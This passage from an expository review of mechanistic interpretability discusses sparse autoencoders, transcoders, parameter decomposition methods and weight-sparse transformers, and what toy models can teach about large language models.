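The results leave open whether the autoencoder found the wrong features. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single entry for it. The dictionary might also have missed the concept or learned it badly. Smith and colleagues thought several of these explanations were probably true, and decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

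The features did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the dataset. One of those that best separated harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They could then predict that a probe might mistake any question for a harmless prompt, so they cleaned the data. De Regt and Dieks ask for this kind of foresight, although here it concerned the dataset more than the model. The cleaning also improved the ordinary probe, which gave the autoencoders a somewhat stronger baseline to beat.

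Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison over many datasets and also found no consistent advantage for autoencoder probes. Simpler methods could find accidental patterns in the data about as well. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that an autoencoder's reconstruction accuracy may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

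### Interpretability scores for an untrained network

Since nobody can label millions of features by hand, researchers usually have a language model do it. The model takes texts that activate a feature and writes a short description of the feature. It then uses the description to estimate how strongly other texts activate the feature, and researchers score the description by how closely these estimates match the real activations.

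Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights and found that automated interpretability scores did not distinguish these networks from trained ones. One likely reason is that even a random network gives each word its own vector. A feature that responds to a single word would have a high score and a clear label that correctly describes what activates it, even though the network has learned nothing about the word.

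Average interpretability scores can also hide unreadable features. Smith and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which only a small group of uninterpretable features reconstructs the activations, while every other feature detects one particular pair of words. If the dictionary is large enough, almost all its features get excellent scores, yet a reader would understand almost nothing about the activations. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often, which would expose this failure. But this weighting alone would not solve the problem of the random transformers, where common words could still produce features that are both frequent and easy to label.

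### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, first author on the DeepMind study, had already questioned the theory behind this work in a personal essay, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He accepts that language models represent many things as directions, and cites Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model in which researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The strong hypothesis also holds that a model's whole computation consists of operations on such directions, and that each direction has a meaning a person can understand on its own. If both claims were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

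Smith objects that a useful variable need not correspond to anything in the input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times usually keeps a counter. The counter has a simple role, but someone who looked only at the inputs that gave it a high value might never guess what it did. They would need to see how the rest of the program used it. Similarly, Smith found features that, in one circuit, seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most strongly suggested narrower meanings. He concludes that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, so researchers cannot always label features one at a time.

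A network might also represent something tacitly, without having a feature for it. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A chess program could look up a stored rule about how knights move, or it could have many circuits that together produce only legal knight moves. In the second case, the program represents the rule tacitly, because no single part represents it. Even when a feature exists, it may leave much of the network's computation unexplained. If researchers find a feature for Arabic, they still have to explain how the network detects Arabic in order to activate it.

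The hypothesis is difficult to test because people define "feature" loosely. One commenter on the essay pointed out that existing methods may be unable to distinguish a model without features from one whose features people cannot understand. Smith replied that researchers could look for a structure that plays a clear role in a calculation but does not fit the view of features as separate directions. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He still finds sparse autoencoders useful for exploring a model, as long as nobody treats their features as the model's true variables.

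### Weights left over from superposition

To explain a network, a researcher needs to know how its features affect one another, as well as having a correct list of them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reuses the superposition model to show why these effects are difficult to determine. It treats the table $W^\top W$ as a set of connections from each input feature to each output feature. The model's task is to copy every feature, so ideally each would connect only to itself.

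In the pentagon, this table has 25 entries. Five connect a feature to itself and do the copying. The other 20, ten of 0.309 and ten of −0.809, exist only because the arrows overlap. Olah and colleagues call these interference weights. They affect the model's output, as when A and C produced a false B, but do not help the model with its task. Someone who read the table as a circuit diagram might look for a nonexistent reason why A should promote B.

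Olah and colleagues trained two toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. Connections in the one-layer language model from *Towards Monosemanticity* had shown a similar pattern, which suggests that real models have interference weights too. The resemblance was closest when the researchers stopped training the toy models early.

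In that simple model, a researcher could ignore the small weights and keep the large ones. This does not work for the base64 feature in the language model, where useful and interfering weights can be equally large. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in size with a harder task with 128 features in 16 dimensions. They then classified a weight as real if removing it noticeably increased the model's error.

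That test is too slow for a large model. A dictionary with 10 million features has 100 trillion possible connections, and a researcher would have to remove each one separately. Olah and colleagues tried quicker measures, such as the size of a connection's average effect and how often the connection has any effect. Some of these measures seemed promising in the toy models.

Anthropic's attribution graphs largely avoid the problem of interference weights because each graph traces how features lead to a model's answer on only one prompt. But predicting what a model will do on new prompts requires knowing the connections between features that hold across prompts. Olah and colleagues suspect that interference weights may be the main obstacle to finding these connections. They also suggest that researchers might be able to ignore interference weights when studying a model's alignment, though they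 are not fully convinced. They mention a separate hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail.

### The right output by another mechanism

Researchers also use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but read a layer's input and predict its output. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues for them on grounds of readability, and they make it much easier to trace how one feature affects another. However, a transcoder replaces part of the network's calculation, so it can produce the right output by the wrong method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that finds absolute values:

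$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On sparse random inputs, a transcoder finds almost exactly these two features for each number. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear again and again, in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises $p$ and outputs it directly:

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

For example, let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On the repeated input, $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the feature has a value of 1 and produces the correct output. If only one or two of the three numbers are 1, the feature stays at zero. The transcoder has memorised $p$, although the original layer does not treat it specially.

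The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut, because describing $p$ correctly takes three active features and the shortcut takes one. A reader might also find the shortcut easier to understand. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the transcoder is behaviourally faithful on this input but not explanatorily faithful.

The difference appears when an input changes slightly. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, the original layer lowers only the first output. The extra feature, acting alone, lowers all three outputs to 0.9. A table called the Jacobian records how much each output responds to a small change in each input. For the first three numbers, the two tables at $p$ are

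$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{shortcut}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty for the difference between these tables during training:

$$\lVert J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, which is 6 in the example. Calculating the full tables for a large layer would take a lot of computation. It takes much less to pick a random direction, measure how each system's outputs respond to a small change in that direction, and penalise the difference. Averaged over many random directions, this gives the same result up to a constant factor. In the toy problem, the penalty removed the memorised feature, although some of the remaining features still differed slightly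 from the correct ones.

A transcoder might still evade the penalty by adding barely active features with large weights, which would change the Jacobian but add little to the sparsity loss. A perfect match may not be desirable either. If a layer spreads a feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the layer's Jacobian will include effects of superposition that a clear explanation should leave out. Researchers would then need to decide which differences to ignore, much as they have to separate real weights from interference.

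Olah describes the note as very preliminary, and a toy problem cannot show how often transcoders memorise inputs in language models. He also points out that a transcoder has less freedom than a replacement for a whole network, because it must match the output of every layer. The example does show that an explanation can have accurate outputs and readable features and still be false.

### Understandable parts or only sparse ones

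A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately with few active features. This objective does not directly reward features that people can understand, and it sometimes conflicts with that aim. Smith gives the example of a model that represents shapes, with three possible shapes and three possible colours. A dictionary could describe every combination with six features, using two at a time, such as "red" and "circle". A larger dictionary could have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one at a time.

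The nine-feature dictionary is sparser, but it doesn't show that the model treats colour and shape separately. If the training data contained no blue triangles, someone with the six-feature dictionary could still predict how the model would represent one, while the nine-feature dictionary would have no feature for that combination. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate feature for every example in its training data would be perfectly sparse but explain nothing.

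The contents of a dictionary therefore depend partly on the size a researcher chooses. They can also depend on chance, as the title of *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) indicates. A feature found in only one dictionary may still be real, since two incomplete dictionaries could each contain a different selection of real features. But the researcher has less reason to think that the language model itself relies on that feature.

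Some features may also need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circular features in language models by grouping related directions from a sparse autoencoder. When they moved a model's activations around one of these circles, its answers to modular-addition problems changed as they had predicted. A sparse autoencoder can approximate a circle with many separate features, one for each stretch of it. Even if every feature were labeled correctly, someone reading the labels one at a time could miss the circle, which is what lets a person predict the model's answer.

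## Splitting a language model's weights, or training them sparse, to get understandable parts

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe a model's activations, which are only the results of its calculations. Goodfire wants to explain which features a model has and how it builds and uses them.

Since 2025, researchers have tried two ways to get understandable parts from a model's weights. Parameter decomposition splits an existing model's weights into simpler pieces. Weight-sparse training produces a new model with almost all its weights at zero, leaving far fewer connections to explain.

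### Three demands on the parts

Many neurons have several unrelated meanings, so Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, 2025) looked for parts that are easier to understand. They treat a network's weights as one long list of numbers and split it into several lists, called parameter components, each as long as the original. Because a component has an entry for every weight, it can cover parts of many neurons, attention heads and layers at once.

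There are infinitely many ways to split a list of numbers like this, so they make three demands:

- The components must add up to the original weights.
- The network should need as few components as possible on any one input.
- Each component should be as simple as possible.

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights spread across several layers. If one component holds exactly those weights, removing it should change the output when the network uses the fact and not otherwise.

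Braun and colleagues call the first demand "faithfulness", but an explanation can meet it without describing the network's actual computation. Random slices of the weights would also add up to the whole, so the other two demands have to rule them out.

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), uses gradient descent to find components that meet all three requirements. For each input, it estimates how much each component affects the output, keeps only the top few, and adjusts them to reproduce the output on their own. A penalty also keeps each component's rank low, meaning the number of independent directions its matrices can respond to.

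### Checking the parts against known mechanisms

Braun and colleagues first tried APD on the toy model of superposition that stores five features in two dimensions, where the mechanisms are easy to identify. The matrix $W$ has five columns, one for each feature's arrow in the pentagon, and each mechanism should consist of one column with zeros everywhere else. Standard methods of splitting a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, could find at most two parts because $W$ has only two rows.

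The five-part split works because removing the other four parts doesn't change the model's output when only one feature is active. Suppose feature A has a value of 1 and the arrows have length 1. In the first step, the parts for B to E multiply zeros, so they contribute nothing. In the second step, B's part adds the overlap of 0.309 to the score for B, and the bias of −0.309 cancels it, so the output for B is zero. Without B's part, the score is −0.309, which the ReLU also turns into zero.

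APD found these parts almost exactly. The average cosine similarity between its components and the true columns was 0.998, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But the components were about 11% too short, and the researchers had to adjust the method to make it work on such a small model. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were about 6% too short.

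Next, they trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, one for each input, so every neuron had to contribute to several. APD found a component for each function. When the researchers removed half of the components, the error usually rose only a little if they kept the ones for the active inputs, but it rose a lot if they removed those too. Some components also partly computed a second function, and this happened more often when the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

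APD was impractical for much larger networks. Every component takes up as much memory as the whole network. The researcher also has to choose how many components the network should use per input, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. In addition, the method's estimates of which components matter are often poor.

### Removing parts at random

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these large components with much smaller parts. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Each responds to one direction in its input, $V$, and writes one direction to its output, $U$. The post *making sense of parameter space decomposition* describes rank-one matrices as a good candidate for an "atom" of neural-network computation, because each can link almost any feature to any other but can do nothing else.

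SPD also trains small networks to predict how important each part is on a given input, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. It then runs the model with weakened parts:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

If a part's importance is 1, its multiplier $m$ is 1 and the part is unchanged. If its importance is 0, $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. SPD trains the parts and the predicted importances to keep the model's output the same under these multiplications, and a penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

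Removing all the apparently unimportant parts at once can make parts that the network uses look unnecessary. For example, if one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged. Weakening them by different random amounts changes the score, which exposes the mistake.

Random removal also makes it harder for a decomposition to include parts that the network does not have. Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on a version of the pentagon model with an extra matrix in the middle that passes every vector on unchanged. A decomposition could wrongly split this matrix into five parts, one for each feature, so that each input appears to need only one part. But if each part handles its own feature correctly, keeping all five makes the output 2.5 times as large as it should be. SPD instead finds two parts that the model needs on every input. A researcher then has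 to group the two into a single mechanism, which is easy in a toy model but harder when nobody knows the right grouping.

SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones that APD could not manage.

### A decomposed language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) extended the approach to a whole language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which makes two main changes to SPD. With thousands of parts, random removal will seldom hit the most damaging combinations. VPD therefore also searches for the way of weakening the supposedly unimportant parts that changes the output most, and trains the decomposition to withstand it.

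The other change is a penalty on parts that the model needs too often. A rank-one part can still combine two mechanisms, because if both write the same direction in response to different inputs, their sum is also a rank-one matrix. The penalty encourages the method to put such mechanisms in separate parts.

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on ordinary text. They split its 24 weight matrices (all but the embedding and unembedding) and ended up with about 10,000 parts in use. The model needs about 205 of these, or 2%, at each token position. When they repeated the decomposition with room for half, twice and four times as many parts, the number in use stayed about the same. Transcoders use more features when they have room for more, so this is some evidence that VPD's parts depend less on the experimenter's settings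 than transcoder features do.

The 205 parts do not fully reproduce the model. Braun and colleagues measured the loss of several versions and found the point in the original model's training at which it had performed equally well:

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
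| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 3.02 means the probability of a typical correct token falls from about 6.7% to 4.9%. Most of a model's training goes into improvements of this size, so an explanation that stops at the important parts describes something like an early version of the model. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder's reconstruction made the model perform about as well as it had 10% of the way through training, although the two models are too different for a close comparison.

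Some combinations of VPD's supposedly unimportant parts can also change the output drastically. After 20 steps of searching for such combinations, the predictions differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.83. The difference rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Braun and colleagues think the decomposition should be more robust, but not perfectly so, because a search can also exploit meaningless interference between parts. They have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

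### "The princess lost her crown"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues looked for the parts behind this prediction and traced two main pathways.

The first pathway begins at "princess", where parts of the first MLP layer respond to words about women. Attention in the last layer carries this information to the position of "lost", and another part there raises the score of "her". Removing that part changes the model's top prediction to "his". The second pathway begins at "lost", where MLP parts respond to the verb and raise the scores of pronouns that could follow it.

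These pathways consist of six parts. When only those six are marked as important and the rest are removed, the probability of "her" is 0.895, higher than in the full model. The six parts also predict "her" after "The lady lost". One might conclude that they explain the prediction and that everything else is noise.

But when Braun and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to leave some of the other parts in, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six parts are enough to produce "her", but they can't suppress the other predictions that the rest of the model would make. A set of 150 parts held up better under the search, though the probability still fell to 0.443. The six-part explanation is readable and partly true. The 150-part one is closer to the truth, but Braun and colleagues don't try to explain all 150 parts, and nobody has yet put it in a form that a person could reason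 with.

In the experiment on "The prince lost", the main pathway responds to both male and female contexts, though more often to male ones. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six parts from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

VPD can also find a mechanism that several attention heads share. In the model's second layer, it found one query part and one key part that together produce attention to recent tokens, and both extend across several heads. Removing the query part greatly reduced this attention, while removing most of the others made little difference. One head in that layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so a researcher might call it the previous-token head, like the one whose output induction heads use, but an explanation based on that head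 alone would have missed part of the mechanism.

### Who judged VPD's parts

A language model did most of the judging. In a test called intruder detection, it received several texts on which a part was important and one on which the part was not, and had to pick the odd one out. VPD's parts scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders when the researchers ignored cases where a part's importance was below 0.1. The test shows that a part responds to a recognisable kind of text, but not what the part contributes to the output. Similar automated scores also did not distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

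The researchers also inspected many parts themselves and found that some of the automatic labels were wrong or incomplete. For example, two query parts mainly respond to the position just after the start of a text, which their labels did not mention.

The researchers tested their understanding in a more demanding way by editing the model. One part responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its output direction to that of the letter "o" and predicted that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, which it did. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* cites this as evidence that VPD finds real computational machinery. However, the researchers chose this edit because it looked easy, and standard fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

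The amount of computation required is another obstacle. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce it by decomposing only what a model uses for a chosen kind of input and leaving everything else in one large remainder. They extracted the parts of a four-layer transformer that handle CSS, a language for styling web pages. This took about 7% of the computation that decomposing the whole model had taken. In a 12-layer transformer, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on how the model handled other inputs.

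### Training a model with mostly zero weights

OpenAI researchers trained a less tangled network instead of trying to find parts in a tangled one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first and then gradually fewer, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in a thousand.

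A neuron in a sparse model can read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. Researchers can also make the model wider without adding nonzero weights, which gives it more room to represent different concepts separately.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they learned which neurons and channels (single numbers that a layer reads or writes) they could delete by freezing them at their average values. They kept the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

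The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss on general Python code. Deleting everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, and deleting only the circuit severely damaged that performance.

### Closing a quotation mark and counting brackets

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and nine connections, and it works in two steps. First, two neurons in the earliest MLP layer respond to the token that opens the string. One detects any opening quotation mark, and the other distinguishes double from single. A later attention head then uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. With simplified numbers:

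| Token | Quote detector (key) | Quote type (value) | Mark the head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | 1 | 1 | `"` |
| `('` | 1 | −1 | `'` |
| Most others | 0 | 0 | None |

The last token always produces the same positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A person can follow this without calculation. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network, so even here the components may do other things on other inputs.

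Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model detects each opening bracket, and an attention head averages these detections over all the tokens so far:

$$\text{estimated depth} \propto \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

A second head then predicts two closing brackets if the result is above a threshold. This is a poor way to count, and anyone who understands it can find inputs that make it fail. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens gives 0.2, and a flat list with one in ten gives 0.1, so the model gets both right. But a nested list with two in 20 tokens also gives 0.1, so the model should wrongly close it with one bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the model wrongly close the list with two.

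Gao and colleagues tried both tricks, and both worked. The long lists caused errors in the complete model as well as the pruned circuit, and in dense models of similar ability. This is what de Regt and Dieks ask of an intelligible theory, and it is unusually good evidence that a description of a small, restricted model can be informative about ordinary ones.

The description still simplifies the circuit. Gao and colleagues merged some redundant nodes by hand and left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 connections between them. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without already having the task in mind.

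The researchers themselves judged whether these circuits were understandable. They interpreted three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They checked their descriptions by changing activations and observing the effects. For all 20 tasks, their main measure of interpretability was the number of connections, which they admit doesn't fully capture what people mean by the word. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), concluded that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

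### What sparsity costs

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes it both more capable and easier to interpret. However, Gao and colleagues have found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

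Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Better software could reduce the difference, but Gao and colleagues think that models of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They do not expect to train an interpretable model at the frontier of capability, but they hope to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3. The circuits in these models could suggest what to look for in more capable ones.

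They also tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones. They trained a four-layer sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a four-layer dense model before every attention and MLP layer. The training objective favored good predictions even when the calculation started in one model and finished in the other.

If the translation works, changing an understandable channel in the sparse model should have a predictable effect on the dense one. Gao and colleagues gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quotation mark. When they translated this change through the bridge, the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers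 call these results preliminary. They could use the same technique to study one important behaviour of a large model, such as deception or refusal, without explaining the rest.

### Explaining a model or replacing it

VPD's parts belong to the model being explained. Any selection of them is a set of weights that the original network could have had, whereas a transcoder can perform calculations that the original network could not. A sparse model is a different network, so its circuits explain a dense model only if the two work in similar ways. The same was true of the transformers that researchers restricted to convert them into programs, though a sparse transformer is a much less restricted language model.

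The sparse circuits are far easier to read, but part of the difference comes from how strictly the researchers tested each kind of circuit. VPD needed 158 parts to explain why its model closes an angle bracket in "< u , v >", while the sparse circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes. When Braun and colleagues dropped the search for damaging combinations, 14 parts were enough. They argue that any method that learns what to delete without such a search is likely to find circuits that are too small. Gao and colleagues choose their circuits in roughly this way, and accept that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The string-closing circuit might therefore also leave out parts that the full model relies on.

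The bracket experiments partly answer this objection, because the researchers predicted errors that the complete model then made. Neither group tested whether people outside the project could use its descriptions to make such predictions.

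## What the cases share, and whether toy models tell us about large ones

The six groups of cases compare as follows:

| Case | What researchers knew in advance | Description they ended up with | Usable without calculation? | How they tested it | How far it holds in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written weights | The algorithm and the job of every weight | Short rules, or steps of an algorithm | Yes for short rules, no for a hash function | Running the model on new inputs | Programs can replace some attention heads at a modest cost |
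| Readable programs | The task, and the algorithm if compiled | RASP or Python code | Yes at 22 lines, no at 2,000 | Searching for inputs that break the program | Only small, specially restricted networks so far |
| Attention-only transformers | The architecture | "Find the last A and copy what came next" | Yes | Ablation, idealised attention, random repeated text | The heads exist, but matter less for few-shot learning than many thought |
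| Modular addition | The task and every correct answer | Adding angles on a circle | Partly | Ablation and compact proofs | Disputed for ordinary addition |
| Superposition | The features and how often each occurs | Overlapping directions | Yes for five features, no for millions | Comparison with the invented features | Mixed |
| Split or sparse weights | The mechanisms of the toy networks only | Small parts and circuits | Yes for the bracket counter, no for 150 parts | Deleting parts and predicting errors | The bracket errors also occur in dense models of similar ability |

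In every row, a person can reason with at least part of the description, but only about a small piece of behaviour. Most of the doubt is in the last column, which is what researchers' arguments over toy models are about.

*MIB*, a 2025 benchmark, is part of the mixed evidence on superposition. It tested how well different methods locate the variables a model uses, on four tasks that included arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the model's activations, while supervised methods did better than both.

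### How-possibly and how-actually understanding

Other sciences have used toy models for much longer, and philosophers have asked how a model known to be false can help us understand the world. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, think the answer depends on whether the model is based on a well-confirmed theory.

Physicists can calculate the Earth's orbit as if only the Sun and the Earth existed. This assumption is false, but they can use Newton's laws to add the other planets and get a more accurate orbit. Reutlinger and colleagues call a model like this an embedded toy model. It can give what they call "how-actually understanding" because it is approximately true of what produces the orbit.

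An autonomous toy model has no such theory behind it. The standard example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of racial segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of agent at random on a grid, and let an agent move if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After a few rounds the grid separated into blocks, although every agent would have accepted a mixed neighbourhood. The model provides how-possibly understanding by showing that segregation can arise without strong prejudice. It does not show that Chicago became segregated in this way, because real residents differ in income and cannot always move when they want to.

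For De Regt and Dieks, a theory must meet the usual empirical standards to give scientific understanding, even if people can foresee its consequences. This rules out astrology. According to Reutlinger and colleagues, the two dismiss how-possibly understanding too quickly as "mere intelligibility". A how-possibly model can settle whether something is possible, help students learn, or give researchers a first version to improve. For example, one model of incomes has pairs of people pool all their money and divide it at random. It reproduces the general shape of real income distributions, and a later version in which people save some of their money fits the data better.

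Making a model more realistic can make it harder to understand. A model of youth unemployment in Stockholm has 87,924 agents, whose characteristics come from demographic data. It is much closer to reality than Schelling's grid, but Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that a researcher could grasp it.

Transformers fit partly into each category. Researchers know the exact equations by which a transformer turns text into predictions, so in one respect every toy transformer has a complete theory behind it. But those equations do not determine which weights training will produce. Physicists can calculate what changes when they add Jupiter to their model, whereas researchers who add an MLP layer to an attention-only transformer have to train the new network and examine it. As an explanation of large language models, a toy transformer is therefore closer to Schelling's grid than to the model of the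 Earth's orbit.

Hand-written weights and RASP programs mostly give how-possibly understanding. They show what attention and MLP layers can compute, which is useful when somebody claims that a transformer could not do a task at all. Interventions support the explanation of the modular-addition networks, so it is a how-actually explanation of those networks. As an account of how a language model adds 67 and 58, it is only a how-possibly explanation.

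### Evidence that links a model to its target

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that researchers can turn a how-possibly explanation into a how-actually one only if they have evidence connecting the causes in the model with the causes in the real system. She calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". Schelling had no evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours drove segregation. Other researchers found limited evidence of this about 20 years later.

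Sullivan compares neural networks that are equally opaque but differ in their link to the world. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know much about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so she thinks they can learn about moles from the network without knowing how it works. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It had unexpected trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors often test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, so it is a poor guide to why people become ill.

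If Sullivan is right, looking inside a network is less important than it seems, at least for someone who wants to learn about moles. Interpretability researchers, however, want to understand the network itself. They still face link uncertainty when they use a small network to learn about a large one. However well they understand the small network, they need separate evidence that the large one works the same way.

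That evidence has to support a particular claim. The evidence that large models contain induction heads is good, but it does not establish that those heads explain few-shot learning. The bracket-counting circuit is linked more directly to ordinary models, because researchers used it to predict errors on long lists that dense models did make. If the dense models had handled those lists correctly, the researchers would have known that the explanation did not carry over.

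### Simple stand-ins for complicated models

Instead of training a small network separately, a researcher can build a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, calls the simplest of these toy surrogate models. If $f$ is the complicated model and $M$ the surrogate, the aim is

$$M(x) \approx f(x)$$

for the inputs that matter. In one of his examples, researchers extracted a decision tree from an opaque model that classified patients as having a high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. A patient or doctor can follow the branches of the tree and see which changes might lower the predicted risk.

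Páez argues that such surrogates differ from the simplified models of physics. Physicists can improve a model of an orbit by adding planets, but a researcher who put back everything a surrogate leaves out would end up with the opaque model again. A surrogate also may not identify the few factors that matter, because many surrogates with different features can be equally accurate. For decisions about releasing defendants before trial, a checklist based only on age and previous failures to appear in court performed about as well as a complicated model trained on 64 features. Good performance is therefore weak evidence of which features a complicated model uses.

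Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the Python programs that replace attention heads are also stand-ins for parts of a model, although many of them are far too large to be toys. Mechanistic interpretability researchers want more from a stand-in than Páez does. His surrogates describe how inputs relate to outputs, but not the algorithm that connects them. They can be useful to a patient even if the original model reaches its predictions in a quite different way.

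Páez is stricter about intelligibility. He will not call a surrogate a toy model until researchers have tested whether its intended users understand it. The diabetes researchers did this by asking people to identify high-risk groups of patients and work out what would change a prediction. People answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the decision tree than with a list of rules. Such tests are uncommon. Of 117 surveyed papers that evaluated one popular kind of explanation, only 36 included a user study.

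Interpretability researchers could copy the diabetes test by giving some people a description of the bracket-counting circuit and others only examples of the model's output, then asking both groups to predict what the model will do with new lists. If the description is intelligible, the people who have it should predict more accurately.

### A simplification that fails on new inputs

The most direct measurement of how a simplified description can mislead comes from a toy model. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. Predicting a closing bracket requires identifying the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed.

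The trained models seemed to match brackets in a way people can follow. The first layer computes how many brackets are open at each position, and the second uses this depth to find the bracket to close next. After `([]`, for example, one bracket is open. The most recent bracket opened at that depth is `(`, so the next closing bracket must be `)`.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the queries and keys in the second layer. They ran 1,000 training strings through the model, found the directions in which these vectors varied most, and discarded the rest. Researchers often do this to make a model's activations easier to plot and interpret. With only four directions left, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on new strings if their pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. When the pattern was new, the original was still almost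 always right, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

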